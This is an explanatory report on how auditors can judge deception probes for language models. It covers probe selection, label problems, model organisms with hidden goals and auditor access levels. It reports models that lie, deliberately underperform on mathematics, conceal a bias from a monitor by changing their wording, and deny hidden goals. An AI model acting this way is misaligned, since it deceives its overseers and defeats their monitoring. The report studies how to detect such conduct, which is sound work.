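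Suppose 1,000 transcripts, each either deceptive or honest, are split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block's labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. With another model's activations, the probe might learn more slowly and give the correct labels probabilities of 0.6 in the second block and 0.9 in the third, for a total of about 471 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needs more examples.

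In Voita and Titov's experiment with ELMo's embedding layer, which processes each word without context, a neural-network probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). However, the description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Of ten probe designs, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter description length. Description length was also more stable across seeds. Changing the seed could reverse the order of the first and second layers by accuracy, but their order by description length stayed the same.

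A second version of the measure counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels. Training then removes units that take more bits to send than they save on the labels. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

An auditor who uses description length doesn't have to choose one "right" probe size in advance. But code lengths are comparable only when the labels, block sizes and training procedure are the same. A short code also doesn't show which regularity the probe found, and that regularity may be a surface cue.

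### Why not use the most accurate probe?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple or selective probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations R and the label T, that is, how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. A probe q gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

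H(T) is the uncertainty about the label without the activations, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average cross-entropy loss per label, in bits. With two equally common labels, H(T) is 1 bit. If a linear probe's loss on new data is 0.5 bits per label, the activations carry at least 0.5 bits of information about the label. If a neural network's loss is 0.2 bits, they carry at least 0.8. The neural network gives the tighter bound, so it is the better estimator, even if its selectivity is low. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although much of language has to be memorised.

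The bound is correct, but the quantity it estimates may not be what an auditor wants. Pimentel and colleagues prove that activations cannot contain more information about the label than the text they were computed from. If every text produces a different activation, the activations contain exactly as much information as the text. In that case, a perfect probe would measure only how well the label can be predicted from the text, which is not specific to the model. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave the definition of "easily" to later work.

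Accessibility matters to an auditor partly because verified examples of deception are scarce, so information that takes a million examples to extract is of little use in an alarm. It also matters because the model's later layers read the residual stream largely through linear maps, as Saurez and colleagues emphasise. Information that a linear probe can read is therefore readily available to those layers, although the probe does not show that they use it.

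The best probe depends on the claim. For an alarm, the developer can use whichever probe works best on new data from the intended setting. For a claim that the model represents deception in a simple form, the result should hold with a simple probe and suitable controls. For a claim that a signal is absent, the auditor should also use stronger probes, because a linear probe would miss a signal like the product of two numbers in the lying example.

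### What a successful linear probe implies

There is a principled argument for linear probes. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give identical output scores for every input. They prove that, under standard technical conditions, the models' final-layer activations are related by

h′ = A·h + c

where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant vector. A linear probe can be adjusted to give exactly the same scores after this change. Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should have this property, since otherwise a result might depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They also prove that the only such families with a limited number of parameters are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

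Linear probes are polynomials of degree one, but the argument is no reason to prefer them to probes of degree two. A full probe of degree two for activations with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million parameters, so Lee and Kondor used a compressed form. On a task that required comparing tokens, the compressed probe raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points over linear probes on Pythia models of several sizes. The theorem about equivalent models applies to the final layer, while developers often place deception probes in the middle of the network. The theorem also shows only that an equivalent probe exists. Training with a penalty on large weights may not find that probe, because the size of the weights changes with the coordinates.

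A successful linear probe doesn't show that the property is one of the main axes along which the model organises its activations. Kutluozen and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that received a scrambled version of two hidden numbers. Once an untrained network had about 100 units, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. They therefore also ran the prediction in reverse, from the property to the activations:

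reverse R² = 1 − (unexplained variance of the activations) / (total variance of the activations)

With 1,024 units, ordinary probes were nearly perfect on all networks. Reverse R², however, was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. On the pretrained DINOv3, linear probes predicted object positions with an R² of 0.88, but those positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% for the untrained copy.

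A low reverse R² counts against a claim that honesty is a dominant dimension of the model's representations. It doesn't disqualify a deception probe, because a small component of those representations can still matter for behaviour. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives such components little weight. A developer who attributes a probe's success to what the model learned should run the same probe on an untrained copy, tuning the regularization penalty separately for each model.

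### The best of 64 probes

These choices multiply, as Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) note in *Does My Representation Capture X?*. Four layers, four rules for the tokens, two forms of probe and two penalties already give 64 variants.

Suppose all 64 have a true AUROC of 0.80. Each measured score includes independent, roughly normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is about what a test set of 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts would produce. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is expected to be

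0.80 + 2.34 × 0.03 ≈ 0.87.

With 64 variants, there is a 96% chance that at least one scores above 0.85. If the developer reports only the best score, that score is a real measurement, and rerunning the script on the same transcripts will reproduce it. But the probe that produced it is no better than the other 63. The expected best score is 0.83 with 4 variants and 0.90 with 2,000, as many as Natarajan and colleagues trained.

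In practice the errors are correlated, because the variants are usually tested on the same transcripts. If the noise has a correlation of 0.75 between variants, the expected excess halves, from 0.07 to about 0.035. The variants may also differ in quality, which makes searching worthwhile. Suppose their true AUROCs are normally distributed around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the noise is independent. The search is then expected to find a better probe, with a true AUROC near 0.85, but the reported score would be near 0.90 and so would still overstate the improvement.

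The simplest remedy is to fix every choice before looking at the test results. The developer can record the layer, tokens, form, penalty, instruction pair and threshold in a dated file and give the auditor the file's cryptographic hash. Because the developer then tests only one variant and cannot pick the best of several, the expected score is 0.80.

If the developer has already searched over combinations, it should report all 64 results. In the example, they would typically run from about 0.73 to 0.87, with a median near 0.80. An auditor could then see that 0.87 is the top of a range, and whether a conclusion depends on one lucky combination. This works only if the list is complete, so the auditor should ask for the log of training runs and not just a summary.

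The third remedy is to choose the probe on one set of transcripts and score it on another. For each of their estimates, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes, chose the best on validation data and reported its result on test data. In the example, the chosen probe's expected score on new transcripts falls back to 0.80. That score would still be noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 on 200 transcripts. The new transcripts should come from different scenarios, because near-copies of the old ones would repeat some of their errors.

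Fresh data also stops being an independent test once the developer has used it to make a choice. If the developer sees the new score, changes the layer and asks for another test, the auditor's transcripts have influenced the choice of probe, so the auditor needs new transcripts to test the next one.

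## Whether a probe score measures the property it is named after

Testing a probe on new transcripts guards against a score that was high by chance, but it doesn't show what the probe responds to. If every deceptive transcript in both the original and new sets begins with an instruction to lie, a probe that detects only the instruction could score 0.97 on both sets, regardless of the random seed or which laboratory runs the test.

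This question arises for the best-known deception probe, a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025 on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. They tested it on scenarios outside the training data, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that its AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which receives an insider tip that company policy forbids it to use. If the model trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie.

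Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could match that figure only by setting the threshold from pooled token scores, as the released code did, instead of transcript scores. The code appears not to match the published method on this point. After they corrected the threshold, recall was 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC. It is also unclear whether a model that plays Alpha and denies having the tip is lying.

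### When a false statement is a lie

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Strategic deception also requires that the model is trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. Researchers cannot see the model's beliefs or aims in a transcript.

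Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum plays dead without reasoning about what the predator will think, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Another model is harder to classify. It learned to assess loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It began to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. That could be a plan to conceal the bias or just a habit that training rewarded.

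Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false statement is a lie, since a novelist who writes a false sentence for a character isn't lying to the reader. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but surrounded the answer with descriptions of its own posture and steady voice, as in a short story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be most likely to write such a prompt, it very often named an AI researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

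A prompt may also change what the model believes. When the system prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen unless the researchers gave it convincing evidence that it wasn't or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, one request to stop role-playing almost always made it return to its real identity. Smith and colleagues therefore think Gemini's claim to be Qwen is better described as sincere.

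Wrong labels can make a worse detector look better. Suppose 30% of the transcripts in the developer's deceptive set contain no lie, and an ideal lie detector can't tell them from the honest ones. It would perform at chance on these 30% and rank the other 70% correctly, so its AUROC would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A probe that only detected the instruction to deceive would score 1.0.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed Gemma 3 models of four sizes to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained linear probes on the last token of the answers. In 29% to 41% of the examples where the model was told to answer falsely, it gave the correct answer anyway. An ideal detector of completed lies would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.86, but the probes scored at least 0.998. On the two models where Kumar checked, the probes did equally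 well on failed and successful lies. They seem to detect that the model is working under a deceptive instruction, though Kumar points out that they might also be detecting an intention to deceive, since a model can intend to lie and fail.

Researchers have tried several ways around the label problem. They can aim to detect known falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false. They then don't have to establish the model's intent, but they still have to establish what it believes. They can also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it sometimes includes a plan to mislead. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the plan is unwritten, and a probe may learn to detect talk about deception instead of deception itself. Or they can build a model organism, a model fine-tuned to have a known flaw such as a hidden goal. They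 still have to check what that model believes, because fine-tuning mainly shapes what it does.

### Removing the words that give the answer away

If a probe depends on telltale text, its score should fall when researchers remove that text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) reports this test for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained model organisms that show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these, AUROC was 0.58 for bias (0.74 in the unfiltered tests) and 0.51 for sandbagging (0.89 in the unfiltered tests).

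A drop after filtering doesn't prove that the probe was only recognising words. The model may do much of its processing of the behaviour at the filtered tokens, so removing them could also remove a real internal signal. This objection doesn't apply to the 0.51 result, because there was no telltale text to remove. But if fine-tuning taught the model to underperform automatically, there may have been no intention for the probe to find.

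Evaluations of monitors that read only a model's output routinely filter out such tokens. The developer in the running example should report its probe's score with and without them. If the score falls from 0.97 to 0.65 without the system prompts, the probe was mostly detecting information that anyone could have read in the transcript.

### Changing the style

A probe can also depend on tone. Kumar asked the Gemma models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. Averaged over the eight styles, the existing probes' AUROC was 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. Kumar suggests that the probes had learned small stylistic differences between honest and deceptive answers, and that larger models erase more of those differences because they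 follow style instructions more faithfully.

Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. On the largest model, the average AUROC for the unseen styles was 0.983. Kumar concludes that the collapse was entirely an artifact of narrow training data, but the experiment doesn't support "entirely", because the new probe also used a different layer (34 instead of 27). A probe trained at layer 34 without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four styles, compared with 0.485 for the old probe at layer 27. So most of the recovery came with the change of layer, and the added styles contributed about 0.06. The choice of layer seems to have mattered a great deal here, although it explained little of the variation in AUROC in Natarajan and colleagues' tests.

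The retrained probe may still be detecting the instruction. If the deceptive system prompt leaves traces in the activations that persist across styles, training on more styles trains the probe to detect them. Kumar thinks the equal scores on failed and successful lies favour this explanation, and says that confirming it or ruling it out would require examples of deception that no system prompt induced.

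### When truth and obedience give the same labels

Jayabahu used a simple game to study an extreme case of a cue that accompanies the property. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks the model for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the other one.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
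| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials the last two columns are identical. A researcher who trains a "truth probe" on these trials therefore gets exactly the same probe as one who trains a "prescribed answer probe". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the columns are opposites, so the same scores give

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it answered falsely on every rival trial. The truth could still be decoded from the model's final-layer activations on those trials, where a probe trained on both ally and rival trials detected it with an AUROC of 1.000. On the same activations, a probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. An auditor who saw only that second score might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing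 it.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the gain. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy carried over from the prompt. When Jayabahu changed the game so that the model had to infer the bit, none of the models deceived reliably. The result is therefore limited to what a low score means in one artificial game. Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the failures of other probes.

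Aliasing doesn't always make a probe's scores misleading. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-trained probe detected the truth on these models with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. An auditor who has only honest transcripts can't know whether aliasing will make the scores misleading for a given model.

The game also shows that refitting a probe after an update can be misleading. On instructed Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a saved probe with probes refitted to each of 14 versions of the system prompt, without changing the model's weights. For one version, both the saved and the refitted probe were perfect on new ally trials, but on rival trials the saved probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. An auditor who fits a new probe to an updated model should therefore include deceptive transcripts in both the training and the test data.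 Otherwise, refitting alone may make the model appear to have changed.

### Compliance probes that ignore the rule

Some developers use probes to check whether a model's output complies with a written rule. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors by deleting the rule, scrambling it or replacing it with another. Accuracy stayed the same for every detector of this kind they tried. In their example, a company keeps personal data for 400 days under a rule that requires deletion within 90. A guard model correctly flags the violation, but also flags it when the rule is missing.

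Several of the guard models never receive the rule, so they could not have passed. Latent Policy Guard does receive it, and identified the applicable clause 91% to 95% of the time. Yet its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, so citing the right rule is weak evidence that a detector applied it.

Sadhu and colleagues also built a test in which neither the rule nor the scenario is enough to predict the label. This invented example has the same structure:

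| | Company deletes the data after 30 days | Company deletes the data after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | complies | violates |
| Rule: keep for at least a year | violates | complies |

A detector that responds only to the scenario gives both entries in a column the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Only step-by-step reasoning passed the researchers' version of this test. All of the fast detectors failed, including the researchers' own activation probe, which had reached an AUROC of 0.952 on an ordinary compliance benchmark.

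That 0.952 is weak evidence that the probe applies a rule, because the benchmark is too easy. A model that only counts the words in the scenario, without access to the rule, did well on four of seven public compliance benchmarks. Sadhu and colleagues therefore consider those four unable to test whether a detector applies a rule. On one of them, DynaBench, the word-counting model scored 0.982 and the activation probe scored 0.784.

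### Transfer to other lies

A probe that measures lying should work on kinds of lies that were not in its training data. Kumar's probes mostly failed this test. On the largest Gemma model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on examples from MASK.

Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar and colleagues, tests probe transfer on 72,863 lies and honest responses written by four open-weight models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs perform near chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on this dataset, which means it tended to rank honest answers as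 more deceptive than lies.

Wording alone can produce a good score on this dataset. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, so a rule that checks whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared lies with honest replies when both read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest.

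The first directions tested were built from role-play by subtracting the average activation of honest characters from that of deceptive ones. With the wording fixed, the three main directions did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen, and about as well as the best random ones on Gemma. On Mistral, one did clearly better.

They also built a direction for knowledge. They took questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, put the same scripted denial after each, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction separated lies from honest denials in the same words on two of the four models, did so only by a small margin on a third, and failed on the fourth. This is among the better evidence that a probe can respond to a model's knowledge and not just to its output, but it isn't conclusive, because the lies and the honest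 denials answer different questions, which the probe may also be able to tell apart. None of the six detectors they evaluated caught half of the lies on any model at a threshold that flagged 1% of a dataset's honest answers.

### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of their outputs. If a probe scores near chance on such a model, the probe may have failed, or the model may not have been lying.

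Fine-tuning two Qwen models produced 13 model organisms with seven hidden behaviours between them. In one, the model believes the user is a woman, uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Only responses whose chain of thought clearly showed the belief were kept.

They also tested whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. The gender organisms acted on it in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. Another type of organism, which deliberately underperforms on mathematics questions in English, reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

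The table compares median results on these organisms with results on lies that the same base models told when prompted. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
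|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes rank the organisms' answers equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.75. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe has a balanced accuracy near chance partly because its threshold was set on ordinary instruction-following answers and doesn't suit these transcripts. A new threshold would raise its balanced accuracy, but the probe would still rank one pair in four wrongly.

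The causes also seem to differ between the two probes. Cooney and colleagues repeated the gender test on models with only a system prompt and no fine-tuning. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe was again near chance, so it apparently doesn't suit this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the fine-tuned models.

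A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours it, because the researchers had selected transcripts in which the chain of thought revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity, because anyone who proves that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected the lie by some other method. Test sets built this way leave out lies that no existing method can reveal, which may be the ones that worry an auditor most.

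### Evidence that probes detect unspoken falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on Cooney and colleagues' seven hidden behaviours. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. The text of each transcript shows whether its last answer is false. For example, an assistant might give a wrong answer and then claim that it was accurate. They tested the probes on falsehoods that the text does not reveal.

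The researchers asked each model organism whether it had a particular hidden goal, sometimes naming its actual goal and sometimes one it didn't have. Before scoring the activations, they removed the chain of thought and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" Their most flexible probe, which combines many layers and tokens, had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, including one the researchers had trained themselves. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at mathematics.

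In a stricter test, two fine-tuned models gave the same denial of the same goal. The denial was true for one and false for the other, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At the researchers' threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Wording can't explain the separation, though a general difference between the two models might. Such a difference can't explain the results within a single model, where the weights are the same and only the goal in question changes.

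One result counts against the possibility that the probe responds to any topic that featured in fine-tuning, whether or not the answer is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. The probe detected the model's denials of this goal almost perfectly for enterprise customers (0.997). For free users, it caught only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate, though the goal and the weights were the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag most of these denials, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have missed the goal.

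Probes also detected falsehoods that nobody had trained into the models for the experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected answers by models developed in China to politically sensitive questions, and all their probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. They used only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes the task easier. In another test, they asked multiple-choice questions ten times each, kept those that the model always answered the same way, and then added a hint toward a different answer. On all but the smallest models, the probe almost perfectly separated the answers that followed the hint from the model's usual answers.

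Asking the model directly worked about as well as the probe. The researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. This had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The result makes it more plausible that the models represent the falsehood, but the probe added little in this test. Both methods may have scored higher because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the chain of thought.

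The label problem also arises with the mathematics organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe's low AUROC of 0.63 is correct, because the model doesn't necessarily believe that it underperforms when it is asked out of context. AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They cite evidence from other tools and may be right. But relabelling the cases where a probe disagrees with the label will give it an excellent score, so an auditor needs evidence about the belief that doesn't come from the probe.

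### Whether the model uses what the probe decodes

Even a valid probe may decode information that the model doesn't use. In Jayabahu's game, for example, a copy of the secret bit might remain in the activations without affecting any later layer. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and checking whether its behaviour changes.

Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation, h′ = h + αw. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along that direction:

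h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w))·w

In the earlier example, h = (2, −1, 0.5) and w = (0.6, 0.2, −0.4), so w·h is 0.8 and w·w is 0.56. This makes h′ about (1.14, −1.29, 1.07), and w·h′ is 0. After ablation, every activation has the same probe score, b. If the model still lies just as often, it probably didn't need that direction to lie.

Patching copies an activation from one run into another, for instance from a run where the model lies into one where it tells the truth. A researcher can copy only the component along the probe's direction, w. If the answer then changes, the model uses the difference that the probe decodes. Patched values come from a real run, so they are less likely to be unnaturally large than those produced by strong steering.

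These tests can disagree. An informal result posted on a web forum covers refusal in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral, and sycophancy in Llama-3. Each direction was built both by subtracting averages and by logistic regression. Steering worked in every case, but ablation often did not. For refusal in Gemma-2, removing the direction obtained from averages raised the refusal rate by 3 points instead of lowering it, while removing a corrected direction lowered it by 17 points. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the direction from averages passed the ablation test, but removing the one from logistic regression had no effect.

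The post's explanation is that a direction computed as a difference of averages can mix the property with a cue. If the harmful requests in a sample also tend to be more formal, the direction partly represents formality. Ablating the direction may then remove the formality and leave the basis for refusal mostly intact. This is plausible, but the experiments cover few models and don't include deception. The post also claims a detection AUROC of at least 0.91 throughout but lists 0.49 for one direction on Mistral.

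Changing a model's behaviour by steering it along a direction does not show what the direction represents. Al Zami and colleagues found that their role-play directions mostly tracked the wording of a denial when the lie was about knowledge. Yet in a small steering test, such a direction made a model disclose a hidden fact less often. A direction that makes a model say "I don't know" more often would change how often it lies, even if the direction does not represent lying. Strong steering can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the property, so the researcher should compare its effect with that of steering along random directions of the same size.

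A failed ablation is also ambiguous, because other directions may carry the same information, or later layers may reconstruct what the researcher removed. A monitor doesn't need to pass this test. Smith and colleagues note that a signal of deception could be a by-product that plays no part in causing it. Such a signal can still serve as an alarm if it also appears in the kinds of deception the auditor is looking for. But a developer that claims to have found the mechanism behind its model's deception needs causal evidence.

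### Which failures better data has repaired

Better training data has fixed the perfect aliasing in Jayabahu's game and made Kumar's probes less sensitive to style. It has probably also improved the detection of hidden goals, though Hollinsworth and colleagues changed the probes and the scoring as well as the data. The clearest evidence for the effect of data alone comes from their tests on AI agents, some of which were instructed to pursue a hidden side task. As the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, the probes kept getting better at detecting the steps that served the side task.

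No such repair exists yet for compliance probes. But the crossed cases of Sadhu and colleagues have clear labels, because anyone can work out whether deletion after 400 days breaks a given rule. Researchers can use these cases to test whether a new detector solves the problem.

Deception often lacks such labels. More transcripts of Gemini as a secret service agent won't show whether it is lying or writing fiction, and more denials from the mathematics organism won't show whether it believes them. Researchers have no confirmed cases of strategic deception that a model never puts into words on which to test a probe. A developer whose 0.97 score comes from instructed lies can claim that its probe detects a model working under an instruction to deceive. To claim more, the developer needs lies that the model wasn't told to tell, and independent evidence that the model believed otherwise.

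## What access auditors get, and what internal evidence has added

An auditor who has collected uninstructed lies still can't score them with the developer's probe unless the developer shares the model's activations or runs the probe in a way the auditor can trust. Companies are reluctant to do either. Experiments comparing audits with and without internal access suggest that this access helps with some audit tasks and hardly at all with others.

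### What an outsider needs to reproduce a score

The developer can most easily hand over a file of stored activations, along with the probe's weights and threshold. The auditor can then recompute w·h + b for every token, combine the scores and check that the AUROC is 0.97. This would expose an arithmetic mistake, but it wouldn't show that the activations came from the audited model, and the auditor couldn't score new transcripts.

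An interface that accepts the auditor's transcripts and returns activations is more useful. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements of this kind that keep the weights on the developer's servers. The auditor still has to trust that the server is running the stated model. The developer also takes a risk, because activations and gradients make a model easier to reverse engineer and might let an outsider recover some of its weights.

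The developer could instead run the auditor's probe next to the model and return only the scores. For a transcript of 2,000 tokens and a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the auditor would receive one number instead of about 8 million. An auditor who ran 4,096 independent linear probes on the same token could still solve for the whole activation from the scores, so the developer would have to limit how many probes an auditor may submit.

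Special hardware can reduce the need for trust on both sides. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it ran without revealing the data inside. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for such evaluations in enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips, but only on small systems that were not in production. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that these tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

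### Levels of access and levels of assurance

What an auditor receives today depends mostly on a private contract with the developer. Two proposals from January 2026 would make these arrangements easier to compare. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
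- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator can also observe some activations and the probabilities of output tokens, and can fine-tune the model on custom data.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can view and change all activations and compute gradients.

At AL1, the auditor in the running example could only read the developer's report of its 0.97. At AL2, the auditor could run the saved probe on new transcripts or train another one, if the developer exposes the right layer. Steering, ablation and patching require AL3, because they change activations rather than just read them. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for releases with significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

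Time is a separate part of access. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with the model. That may be enough to rerun a saved probe, but probably not to build new model organisms or train several sparse autoencoders. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so that evaluators test a different version from the one it releases.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. It treats access as one of several conditions for that confidence.

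| Level | Typical duration | Access to the model | What the audit can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus written reasoning and logits | Intentional concealment, and capabilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
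| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and checks of the hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

The two scales don't match exactly. AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token, but Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access.

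The plan recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. The plan projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of that year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

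AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would make much use of the developer's probe. Auditors at this level rerun a sample of the company's internal evaluations and can detect cherry-picking, such as a report that gives only the best of 64 probes. They also use model internals to search for sandbagging. The methods for AAL-3 include "comprehensive interpretability research". The plan therefore treats internal analysis as a method for auditors, but it doesn't name a metric that a developer must report or set a minimum score for one.

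### What the EU Code asks for

The most detailed official text on evaluator access is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act classes as having "systemic risk". According to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of the EU's member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

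Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test such a model, unless it is at least as safe as a model that has already been through the process, or the company can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early. The evaluators must have adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". They must also receive, as appropriate, information such as the system prompt and relevant training data. They must have enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases.

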